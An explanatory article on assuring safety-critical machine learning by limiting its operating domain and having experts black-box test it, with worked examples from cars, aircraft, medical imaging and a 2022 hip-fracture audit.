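# Restricted deployment and expert black-box testing as quality assurance for safety-critical machine learning

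## How limits on use make a black box testable

Deciding beforehand where a system works, what it works on and who operates it lets experts test a learned component that nobody can check by reading its code. For example, a collaborative robot arm, or cobot, works beside people in one fixed factory cell, where a learned vision system locates the parts the arm picks up. A robot-safety engineer can collect the parts and situations that will occur in that cell and judge whether the system handles them correctly. Similarly, an eye-screening tool checks one kind of retinal photograph for signs of disease, so an eye specialist can collect photographs of that kind and judge whether the tool reads them correctly.

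Restricted deployment with expert testing is a method for assuring safety-critical systems that contain machine learning. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as a train's brakes or a radiation therapy machine. A machine-learning component gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In black-box testing, testers choose the inputs and judge the system only by its outputs. The operating domain, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), is the stated set of conditions under which the system has to work.

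*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, treats risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in the setting where it is used. The tolerable risk for a commercial airliner differs from that for the same aircraft in military service. A safety claim about any system, with or without machine learning, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use.

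### What sets learned software apart

Ordinary safety-critical software starts from a written specification. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and when the program gives a wrong answer they can usually find the faulty line. The National Academies committee points out that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, and *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) similarly says that the data encode the requirements. This specification always has gaps because no one can collect an example for every possible input. Safety therefore depends on assuming smoothness, roughly that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs.

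Training fills the gaps with whatever pattern fits. The National Academies committee cites a classifier for telling bears from dogs whose answers depended heavily on snow in the background. No line of code linked snow to bears, so a code reviewer could not have found and removed the rule. The classifier had a large set of numerical parameters (a modern network has millions or billions), which an algorithm had adjusted together to reduce errors on the training data. An engineer cannot search those parameters for the one responsible for a given mistake.

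The smoothness assumption can also fail outright. Researchers added an imperceptible pattern to a picture of a school bus, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled the result an ostrich. When a program follows written rules, a tester can often argue from the code that a range of inputs follows the same path, so one test can stand for many. But if a learned component classifies one photograph correctly, that is weaker evidence than one might expect that it will classify similar photographs correctly.

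Two other approaches to assurance examine the inside of the network. The first tries to prove that the outputs stay within bounds for every input in a stated range, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem. The second tries to work out which computations produce a model's behaviour, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

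A test result holds only for inputs like the ones in the test. The National Academies report describes a learned controller that flew a racing drone half a second faster than the Swiss champion, but human champions easily beat the same controller after a small change to the track. A component's failure rate can therefore be stated only for a particular population of inputs.

This also explains how software can have a meaningful failure rate. A program in a given state always returns the same output for the same input, which is why existing safety standards set no probability targets for software. But some inputs trigger a fault, and which inputs arrive is partly a matter of chance. A stated operating domain defines which inputs count, so testers can sample from it and estimate how often a fault will appear.

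### The argument in four claims

The case for a system of this kind rests on four claims:

1. The people responsible have stated the operating domain.
2. Inside that domain, the component's failure rate is below a tolerable level, with a stated degree of confidence.
3. The system stays inside the domain.
4. When the component fails anyway, something catches the failure, or the failure does little harm.

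Safety engineers already write arguments like this, called safety cases or assurance cases. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adopt a definition of a safety case as an argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. For a cancer-screening tool, their guidance requires developers to define which types and configurations of X-ray device may supply the images, and to record how far an independent clinician checks the output. The list of devices helps define the domain, and the clinician's check affects whether anyone will catch the remaining failures.

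Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put numbers on an argument very close to this one. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs from a car's camera. The domain is public streets in Germany. A dangerous failure is a missed stop sign with no warning to the rest of the car, and the target is that this should happen for at most 0.002 of stop signs, or two in a thousand. In slightly simplified notation, their bound is

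$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le p_{\text{fail}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{caught}}) + p_{\text{out}}$$

Here $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the highest failure rate inside the domain that is still compatible with the test results, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability that the component is working outside its domain, and $p_{\text{caught}}$ is the share of failures that a monitor detects while the car is driving. (An exact version would shrink the caught share slightly to allow for time outside the domain; with the numbers below the difference is under one in a million.)

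Suppose first that the car never leaves the domain and has no monitor. The testers need to show that $p_{\text{fail}}$ is at most 0.002, and Kläs and colleagues ask for 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, the component must miss fewer than 149. This limit is stricter than the 200 misses that a rate of 0.002 would allow, because the component may do better on the test sample than its true failure rate would predict.

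The car may sometimes cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues put the probability of such out-of-domain use at 0.0005. They count every instance as a certain failure because there are infinitely many inputs outside the domain and no way to test a representative sample of them, so no evidence would support a lower failure rate. This lowers the allowance for failures inside the domain to about 0.0015. If a monitor flags 85 of roughly 200 failures in testing, the testers can claim with the same confidence that it catches at least 30%, which raises the allowance to about 0.0021.

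The numbers are invented, but they show what happens when each claim is removed. Without a stated domain, the bound cannot be calculated, because nobody can say which images to sample or when the car has left it. If the recogniser misses 3% of stop signs inside the domain, the bound rises above 0.02, ten times the target, even if the other claims hold. If one stop sign in a hundred lies outside the domain, the bound cannot fall below 0.01, even if the recogniser is perfect on German streets. Without the monitor, a component that only just meets the 0.0021 allowance misses the target, because the total rises to about 0.0026. In each case the car may still be safe, but nobody has grounds for saying so.

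Some terms in the formula can be estimated much more reliably than others. Tests can estimate $p_{\text{fail}}$ if the test images are representative and their labels correct. If just one label in a thousand is wrong, Kläs and colleagues calculate that the permitted number of misses in their simplest case falls from under 149 to under 64. Estimating $p_{\text{out}}$ usually requires some expert judgement, and they ask the experts to be pessimistic. A satellite-positioning check can lower $p_{\text{out}}$ by a calculable amount because it detects nearly every trip across the border. Kläs and colleagues also recommend statistical detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but they doubt that the detectors' effect belongs in the sum, because nobody has a representative collection of everything outside the domain.

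*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also proposes a guarantee that holds only within a defined domain. A certificate, issued before deployment and without access to the model's internals, guarantees that the probability of failure within that domain does not exceed a chosen limit. The certificate does not cover inputs from outside the domain, so a separate mechanism has to flag them while the system runs.

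### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

The claim about catching failures matters a great deal in practice, because learned components fail far more often than safety engineers usually accept. The best image classifier cited by the National Academies committee gets 97.0% of cases right on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Its 3% error rate is thirty million times the one in a billion that the committee gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a share of benchmark pictures and the other is a target for a complete system, and the committee was describing the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Still, even a classifier a hundred times better would leave most of the gap in place.

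The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap on their own, and that engineers have to design systems that meet the target even though their learned components do not. A car might carry radar and lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, for when camera recognition fails. Or the component might output an uncertainty estimate for each case, so that the system can slow down when uncertainty is high. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) similarly argues that, for many applications, developers will not be able to make a model's remaining failures tolerably rare, so measures during operation have to reduce the risk. The tolerable failure rate for the component thus depends on how much the rest of the system can compensate for its failures.

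The committee's main finding was that the machine-learning and safety-critical communities "have different methods, standards, and cultures", and it saw minimal interaction between them. In its view, machine-learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks. The rules in some of these fields forbid certain uses of machine learning altogether. Machine-learning evaluation mostly measures a model by itself, usually for accuracy, and methods for evaluating the complete system in its setting are much less developed. This gap is a problem for the four-claim argument, because only the claim about the failure rate concerns the component alone.

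*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports two committee members' explanations of the divide. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, said that machine-learning researchers care mostly about average accuracy and safety engineers about the worst case. George Pappas, the committee's chair, said that the two fields have opposite design philosophies. In safety engineering, he said, "we restrict the domain to achieve a certain safety performance", whereas the goal in machine learning is a model that works in every environment. Machine-learning teams often don't write the domain down, so it is defined only by the range of conditions in the training or test data.

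A component can have a low failure rate across its stated domain and still do badly in one part of it, because training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over rare ones. The National Academies committee therefore asked for verified accuracy throughout the domain and suggested dividing it into scenarios, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm. It also warned about "open worlds", where unanticipated objects or diseases appear even within the stated limits. Testers can check a detector for such novelties only against ones they already know, and they cannot confirm before deployment that future ones will be similar. This matters more in some settings than in others, and the committee noted that a self-driving car has a much less predictable environment than an industrial robot can have.

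## Defining and narrowing the operating domain

A written operating domain is a list of attributes, such as light level, camera model or patient age. Each attribute has a permitted range and a person or device assigned to keep the system within it. The list also contains assumptions that the designers rely on without checking every time. For a cobot cell, engineers might specify 500 to 800 lux on the workbench and install a sensor that stops the arm when the light is outside that range. They might also assume that the supplier will not change the colour of the parts.

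Some of the ranges that define an operating domain depend on each other. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. If the limits were listed separately, as "up to 70 mph" and "rain permitted", the domain would include driving at 70 mph in the rain.

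### From cars to aircraft and medical devices

The car industry introduced the operational design domain, and later definitions build on the one in SAE J3016, the standard that grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Khastgir's PAS 1883, a specification from the British Standards Institution (BSI), provides a vocabulary for describing a domain. It sorts attributes into scenery (roads, junctions, traffic lights), environmental conditions (mainly weather) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). A city council might use this vocabulary to specify a shuttle service it wants to buy, and a manufacturer might use it to state what its vehicle can do.

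To enforce the operating domain, PAS 1883 also requires the vehicle to monitor itself and its surroundings, and the vehicle may have to bring itself to a safe stop when conditions change. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher can do the monitoring instead. Under the specification, a developer who lists only "motorways" has to comply with every kind of motorway in the taxonomy, including those with active traffic management, so leaving out detail widens the domain.

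ISO (2023) drew on PAS 1883 for its standard ISO 34503, and BSI (2025) then turned PAS 1883 into guidance on using ISO 34503. Under ISO 34503, a level 5 vehicle has an unlimited operating domain because it can operate everywhere, so testers would have no bounded set of conditions to sample.

Aircraft engineers had long specified operating conditions under other names. A flight envelope, for example, gives the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) extends this practice to learned components by giving each layer of the system its own domain. In its example, a component that helps during take-off has to work at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too little training data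 from airports below sea level, so the model's domain starts at sea level and something else has to cover the lower altitudes. The paper also lists the health of the system among the domain's parameters, for instance whether the component should still work after a sensor fails.

For farm machinery, the domain description has to cover the job as well as the field, so *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) adds the work process to the scenery. Its framework derives the domain from use cases, system capabilities and a hazard analysis.

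The medical counterpart of an operating domain is a device's intended use, meaning the condition, patients, equipment and users for which a regulator has authorised it. The main difference is that an intended use includes the users, whereas PAS 1883 excludes the human driver from the domain, although the driver must still respect its limits. The users matter because an image-reading tool that is safe for a specialist may be unsafe for someone who can't recognise its mistakes.

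### How one random case would be drawn

A failure rate depends on how often each permitted condition occurs, which neither a list of ranges nor a statement of intended use specifies. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy would be 90.7%. If the developer had promised 90%, the first tester would pass the classifier and the second would fail it, though both had stayed within the domain.

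Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, ask for a "technical distribution", a description in words of how to gather random cases one at a time so that they cover the whole application. It includes the camera resolution, the X-ray machine's specification, the instructions for positioning patients and the region of use. The wording must be clear enough that engineers who know the application but did not develop the system would all understand it the same way.

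Nessler and colleagues use the example of a knife to explain why stating an intended purpose is not enough. The knife is meant to cut vegetables, and its makers trained it on apples, broccoli, ripe watermelons and a few others. It then squashes crooked cucumbers and fails on one variety of apple. No one can say whether the knife meets its purpose, because "cutting vegetables" does not specify which vegetables count or how often each comes up. They would instead ask how probable it is that the knife fails to cut a vegetable while someone is preparing a meal in a private household in Europe. That question has a numerical answer, which would probably differ for a restaurant kitchen or for households in China.

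The draft EU AI Act of 2023 asked developers for an intended purpose and sufficiently representative data. Critics of the draft considered "sufficiently representative" meaningless for a test set unless the set was drawn at random from a well-defined distribution after training had finished.

They concede that nobody can write a realistic application down as a mathematical formula, so they settle for a procedure in words. Wiesbrock tries to get closer to a formula, using automatic trains as the example. Experts state how often each condition occurs on its own and describe how conditions influence one another (summer is warmer than winter, for example). An algorithm then fills in the rest to produce a joint probability model, from which testers can draw cases. This is useful for rare combinations that testers could wait years to encounter, but the sample is only as accurate as the experts'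 estimates, whereas cases drawn from real operation automatically have the right proportions.

### Four ways to narrow a domain

Developers can narrow a domain by changing the environment, the inputs, the task or the users. In a factory, engineers can install constant lighting, put up a fence and build a fixture that holds every part at the same angle. The component then rarely has to handle shadows or tilted parts. Changing the environment is probably the best kind of narrowing where it's possible, but it requires control over the surroundings. A hospital can't standardise its patients, and a car company can at most choose a district with simple roads.

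Restricting the inputs can mean accepting only images from one camera or one angle. The other cases still occur, and someone has to handle them another way. If a clinic's tool rejects a third of its photographs, staff still have to read that third.

Narrowing the task to one finding or one motion leaves experts with fewer kinds of output to judge. It can also mean removing tools from an AI agent, a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones, which have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools those tasks require. But a narrow task also creates a risk that users who don't know the system's limits will take the absence of a warning as a clean result. For example, a system that detects only fractures gives no warning of a bone tumour in the same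 image.

Restricting who can use a system affects how many of its remaining failures users will catch. Nessler and colleagues compare car navigation with an app that identifies mushrooms. Developers of the navigation system can assume an experienced driver, who will notice that a suggested turn is illegal. The mushroom app will probably attract people who know little about mushrooms and may eat what it recommends. The same error rate could be acceptable in navigation but deadly in the mushroom app, so Nessler and colleagues want a clear profile of the intended user before anyone assesses the risk.

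### A wrist X-ray tool

The table gives a domain for an invented tool that looks for wrist fractures in X-ray images.

| Attribute | Limit | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Emergency department of one hospital | The supplier installs the tool only on that department's network |
| Patient | 18 or older | Software reads the date of birth in the image file |
| Equipment | Two named models of X-ray machine | Software compares the model in the image file with a list |
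| Views | One frontal and one side view of the same wrist | The radiographer confirms the views, and software rejects incomplete pairs |
| Wrist | No cast and no metal implant | The radiographer ticks a box before sending the images |
| Age of injury | At most seven days | The doctor asks the patient |
| Task | Flag a suspected fracture of the radius, one of the two forearm bones | The software has no other output |
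| User | Emergency doctors who have completed a short course | Personal login |
| Review | A radiologist reads every examination within 24 hours | The records system keeps the case open until the radiologist signs |

The limits on equipment and views narrow the inputs, while the task and user rows directly narrow the task and the range of users. Almost nothing here changes the environment, apart from the radiographer placing the wrist in a standard position. Enforcement varies a lot in strength. Software will stop nearly every examination from the wrong machine, but the limit on casts depends on a busy radiographer filling in a box, and the limit on the age of the injury depends on the patient's memory.

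The table is still not a technical distribution, because it doesn't fix the proportions. A suitable description might say that testers pick one examination at random from all wrist examinations in this department over the next twelve months, with the same chance for each. If it breaks a limit in the table, they discard it and pick again. They take both images exactly as the tool would receive them. A full year includes icy weeks when many people fall. Picking examinations rather than patients means someone who comes in twice counts twice, as they do in the tool's workload. Testers can't yet draw from the next twelve months, so in practice they would use the last twelve and assume that the two years are similar.

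### Deriving a domain from data

Experts usually write the domain early in development, and for complicated systems they may not know how the attributes interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain afterwards from recorded operation. Each recorded state, such as a particular combination of speeds and distances, becomes an anchor point. A score $\alpha_i(x)$ measures how close a new state $x$ is to anchor $i$, falling from 1 at the anchor towards 0 far away. The scores combine as

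$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

so the total is high if $x$ lies close to at least one anchor, or moderately close to several. A state belongs to the domain if its total reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold with recorded states that they had kept out of the construction, so that it should exclude at most 10% of future states of the same kind. If engineers know of forbidden states, the method shrinks the influence of nearby anchors until each forbidden state scores below a chosen maximum.

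The method was tested on two preliminary versions of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. The correct domain was already known in both cases, so the derived domain could be checked against it. More than 99% of the test states inside the derived domain also belonged to the known one. But the derived domain contained only 59% of the valid test states for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recordings included no states from large parts of the known domain.

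In a separate experiment, Christensen and colleagues declared one region of the vertical domain off limits and compared their method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes enclosing all the recorded states. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from the forbidden region. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% after the researchers gave it known forbidden points. A hull includes any gap between recorded states, even where the combination of altitude and speed is unsafe or physically impossible.

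These are good results for avoiding gaps in the data, but the derived domain describes where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If pilots often flew in a dangerous condition, the domain will include it. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the domain as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case and as a support for expert judgement. It seems most useful for comparison with an expert's list, since each disagreement points either to missing data or to an attribute the expert overlooked.

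### What goes wrong

Omitting an attribute is probably the most dangerous mistake, because there is no sign that anything is missing. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off domain with a maximum speed of Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft and forgot to write it down, or they missed a requirement that will be discovered only in operation.

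Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that meet every listed limit but would fall outside the domain if the list had one more parameter. Suppose the wrist table had no row for casts, and the testers happened to collect only images without casts. An image with a cast would then pass every check and reach a tool that nobody had tested on casts. The rule in PAS 1883 that unlisted details count as included gives some protection, but only against omissions that the people who wrote the taxonomy had thought of.

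Other limits cannot be checked while the system is running, even if they look precise. PAS 1883 excluded monitoring requirements, and ISO 34503 later included a separate clause on monitoring attributes. In the wrist example, the age of the injury is one such limit, and including it can weaken the safety argument. Suppose the tool misses or misreads 3% of all cases, and 2.5% if it sees only injuries from the last seven days. If one accepted examination in a hundred shows an older injury anyway, that examination counts as a certain failure in the bound of Kläs and colleagues. The bound on the failure rate is then about 3.5%, compared with 3% without the limit. Unless the developers can find a more reliable check, they would do better to drop the limit and include older injuries in the tests.

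A domain can also become so narrow that the tool loses its value, even when each limit seems modest. Suppose the department takes 4,000 wrist X-rays a year. Excluding children, who are a quarter of the patients, leaves 3,000. If 15% of those patients have a cast or an implant, 10% of the remainder have an older injury and 20% of the X-rays still left come from another machine, the tool can read 1,836, or 46% of the original total. The hospital has to keep its old procedure for the excluded patients, and doctors have to remember which procedure applies to whom. They may also be tempted to leave a box unticked so that the tool will accept an image.

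### Whether a general-purpose model can have a domain

Large language models have no obvious operating domain, since people use the same model for tax questions, programming and medical advice. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can assess the risk of such a model without first defining its operating domain, because it has too many possible applications and therefore too many possible harms. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. On this view, developers should state the application, the users, the people and assets at risk and the parts of the system where harm could arise, and repeat the assessment for each intended use.

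Work from 2026 partly supports Khlaaf's claim. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which concerns the most capable general models, risk management has to establish the system's intended application, operating conditions and boundaries. But it also has to cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and there is little guidance on where to draw the boundary when a product combines components from several companies. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) proposes testing in two stages. Testers first examine the model's general behaviour, including harmful output and susceptibility to manipulation, before they know the application. Only in the second stage do they estimate operational risk, for a specific use. This seems right, and it weakens Khlaaf's claim only slightly. General tests can reveal that a model gives dangerous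 medical advice, but how often this will hurt someone depends on who asks and what they do with the answer.

The argument is useful in practice only if developers can keep a general model within a narrow domain. The simplest method is to write the limits into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used such prompts to turn each model into 21 assistants with one job each, then asked them 3,351 exam questions unrelated to those jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of these questions, GPT-5 98.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 95.1%, and all three accepted at least 94% of valid requests. Models with downloadable weights varied far more. The smaller Llama model refused only 25% of the off-topic questions, while the larger Mistral model refused 99.9% but also refused 27% of valid requests.

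These models date from 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones, but the best refusal rates are already good enough for some purposes. If one request in fifty is plainly off topic, a model that refuses 95% of them gives an off-topic answer to one request in a thousand, and a model that refuses 99.9% does so for one in 50,000. However, exam questions are mostly easy to recognise as off topic, and a question about an ankle would be harder for a wrist assistant to recognise. Most of the models also did worse when Lei and colleagues disguised the off-topic questions as valid ones.

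Disguise matters because users of a chat assistant write their own inputs and, unlike with X-ray images, can keep rephrasing them after a refusal until something works. Nessler and colleagues therefore think testers can measure performance on typical first prompts, which could form a certifiable domain, but cannot use random samples to predict what a user will find by searching deliberately.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a mathematical guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. They train a small guide model only on text from the permitted domain. The large model proposes an answer, and a filter compares how probable the answer is under each model. If the large model finds it much more probable than the guide does, the filter rejects it. After $T$ rejections the system declines to answer. The probability that the system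 gives a particular answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ then satisfies

$$P(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y)$$

where $N$ is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), $k$ sets how strict the filter is and $G(y)$ is the probability of the answer under the guide. The guide never sees the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise the bound.

The guarantee lowers the model's accuracy. On a test of medical questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when Emde and colleagues required a bound of one in 100,000 on the probability of each off-domain answer, and to 47.7% with a bound of one in ten billion. They calculate that a service with ten requests a second needs a bound of about one in a billion to limit such answers to one a year, so a busy service would need a bound near the strict end of this range, where the score drops most. The bound also covers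 only a finite test set of off-domain answers, each considered separately. The filter checks the answer without the question, so a tax assistant that can say "once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due might also say it when asked how often to shower.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) looks for out-of-scope requests in the model's internal activity, which a black-box tester can't access. Removing a tool prevents the actions that depend on it without any need to detect out-of-scope requests. An assistant without a tool for changing prescriptions can't change one, whatever the user writes, although it can still give bad advice about the dose.

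## How experts design and judge the tests

Once the operating domain is written down, experts can choose test cases from it and decide what counts as a correct answer to each. They need the representative random sample described earlier to measure the failure rate, and a targeted set of cases that someone has reason to think the system will get wrong. The targeted set can't be used to measure the failure rate, because it contains a much higher share of difficult cases than ordinary use does, but it exposes kinds of failure that might appear only once or twice in a random sample. For example, if one wrist in 200 has an old, healed fracture, a random sample of 400 wrists contains about two of them, and a tool that misreads both can still score 99.5%.

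Most of the experts' judgement goes into the targeted collection. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for this work that both hospitals and developers can follow. It starts from a list of hazards and includes three kinds of testing. In subgroup testing, auditors compare performance across kinds of patient or image. In adversarial testing, they select or alter inputs to provoke errors. In exploratory error analysis, they read the errors one by one and look for patterns.

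### From hazards to test cases

Experts start with the possible harm and work backwards. Liu and colleagues borrow an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which experts go through a task step by step and write down what could fail and what would follow. They rate each failure for its severity, its frequency and the chance that someone will notice it in time, then combine the ratings into a "risk priority number". The table shows an example for the invented wrist tool described earlier, using invented scores from 1 to 4. The priority here is severity times frequency.

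| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Priority | Cases to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a hairline fracture and the patient goes home without a splint | 3 | 3 | 9 | Fractures that only a later scan revealed |
| The tool misreads a wrist with diseased or deformed bone | 3 | 2 | 6 | Wrists with known bone disease |
| The tool flags a healed fracture as new | 1 | 3 | 3 | Wrists with a fracture more than a year old |

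Counting errors on a random test set gives a missed fracture and a false alarm equal weight. An emergency doctor knows that the missed fracture may heal crooked, while the false alarm probably leads only to a second look. Liu and colleagues warn that the priority number in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) only ranks risks, and that a low number should not be treated as proof of safety. The scores are subjective, and FMEA has known problems with reproducibility and completeness. It is mainly useful for deciding which cases deserve the experts' limited time.

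Testers then divide the domain into classes of cases that should behave alike, so that a few cases can represent many. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, developers who apply to the US Food and Drug Administration usually divide by patient (age, sex, race), by imaging device and protocol, and by the type or size of the disease. Combining just three age bands, two X-ray machines and four types of fracture gives 24 classes. Outside medicine, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's guidance for robots and autonomous systems, *Verification of the learned model*, likewise calls for evidence on every operating scenario in the defined environment.

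A model may perform differently on cases that look alike to an expert. Liu and colleagues describe a detector for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with an AUC of 0.87. (The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) The AUC was 0.94 on X-rays showing a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the detector had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. It did worse on untreated patients, who needed it most. Someone who knows how hospitals treat a collapsed lung would think to sort the images this way. Hospital records rarely label such features, so the testers usually have to label the images themselves.

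### Changing an input on purpose

After dividing the domain, experts add conditions that they suspect will trigger errors. Liu and colleagues use the term "adversarial testing" in medicine mainly for asking how a change in the input would change the output, whereas in computer security it means imitating an attacker. They cite DeGrave and colleagues, who showed that the position of a patient's shoulders and the letter marking the side of the body could mislead a detector of COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

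Testers can use metamorphic testing to check a suspicion like this routinely. They change an input in a way that should not affect the correct answer, then compare the outputs for the original and changed versions. For example, a tester could move the side marker to a different corner in each of 500 chest X-rays and run the detector on both versions. The marker has nothing to do with the lungs, so any change in the diagnosis is an error. The tester doesn't need to know which patients had COVID-19, and can therefore use images that have no reference standard.

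A detector that gives the same wrong answer twice will pass a metamorphic test, so these tests can only supplement the others. They also depend on an expert to confirm that the change is harmless. Mirroring the whole X-ray, for example, puts the heart on the wrong side of the chest. This is a rare condition, and a different output could be right, but a programmer might think mirroring is as harmless as moving the marker.

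The simplest metamorphic test is to submit the same input again. A conventional image classifier with fixed parameters will normally repeat its answer, but a general-purpose model that reads images may not. *ClinEdge* (2026), a collection of difficult real cases for such models, sorts clinicians' notes on the models' mistakes into 18 failure modes, including one in which the same system gave materially different answers to the same case on different dates. Testers of these systems therefore have to repeat each case and record the date and version.

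### Deciding what the right answer is

Testers score each output against a reference standard, an answer they have reason to trust. In draft guidance, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but accepts a radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as alternatives. An operation or biopsy provides information that isn't in the image, so it can reveal a mistake that both the tool and a radiologist would make.

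Most tests use weaker standards. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets for testing eye-imaging tools, and in most of them the standard came from people grading the same images given to the tool. One person graded the images in 17% of the datasets, two people in 26% and three or more in 25%. The developers did not specify the number for the remaining third.

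Seemingly minor choices in test design can change the result. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, three senior radiologists discussed each disputed scan for blood clots in the lungs, and the researchers excluded those the radiologists couldn't settle. This avoids scoring the tool against a guess, but such scans will also occur in practice, and the tool's accuracy on them is unknown.

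A worse mistake is to let the tool help set the standard it is judged against. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a test of software for reading X-rays of dogs and cats, in which the "correct" answer was the majority opinion among the radiologists and the software itself. The experts who set the standard should therefore work without seeing the tool's output.

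Experts may need more information than the tool gets. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, a study of an eye-disease tool, graders judged each case first from the current scan, then with earlier scans, and finally with the medical records. Comparing the three grades helps testers separate mistakes in reading a scan from cases that nobody could have judged correctly from that scan alone.

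Once the answers are fixed, testers run a frozen version of the system on the chosen cases. The experts then examine the failures. Liu and colleagues suggest reviewing misses and false alarms separately, comparing them with cases the system got right, and looking for shared features and surprising mistakes. They call a repeated error under particular conditions a failure mode. They would also count a correct answer as an error if the system clearly reached it for a bad reason, because the same reason will probably produce wrong answers later.

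### The hip-fracture audit of 2022

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, applied this procedure to a neural network that detects hip fractures. The network was trained on 45,786 X-ray images of single hips, including 4,861 with fractures, from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. For testing, the researchers set aside 4,577 images from other patients, including 640 with fractures. They established the correct answers from X-ray reports, later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons confirmed 91.4% of the fractures while treating them.

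The researchers then compared the detector with five radiologists on a selected set of 200 hips with fractures and 200 without. The detector's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At a threshold of 0.62, which the researchers had fixed beforehand, the detector found 95.5% of the fractures (its sensitivity) and cleared 99.5% of the healthy hips (its specificity). No doctor in the study exceeded 94.5% sensitivity or 97.5% specificity.

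The scoring probably favoured the detector. Radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", and the main analysis counted this as a missed fracture. When the researchers counted such answers as fractures, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, too close to the detector's to distinguish them clearly with a sample of this size.

The detector then did much worse on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in the United States. At the threshold of 0.62, it missed 10 of 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75%. Many of the fractures' scores now fell below the threshold, but a tester who reported only the AUC would not have noticed this shift. The AUC was still 0.980 because the detector ranked nearly all the fractures above the healthy hips. To get the sensitivity back above 95%, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which reduced the specificity to 87.8%. They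 concluded that the detector would have been clinically unusable at Stanford without this adjustment. Oakden-Rayner (2021) had no reasonable explanation for the shift in scores in an earlier version of the study, part of the thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*.

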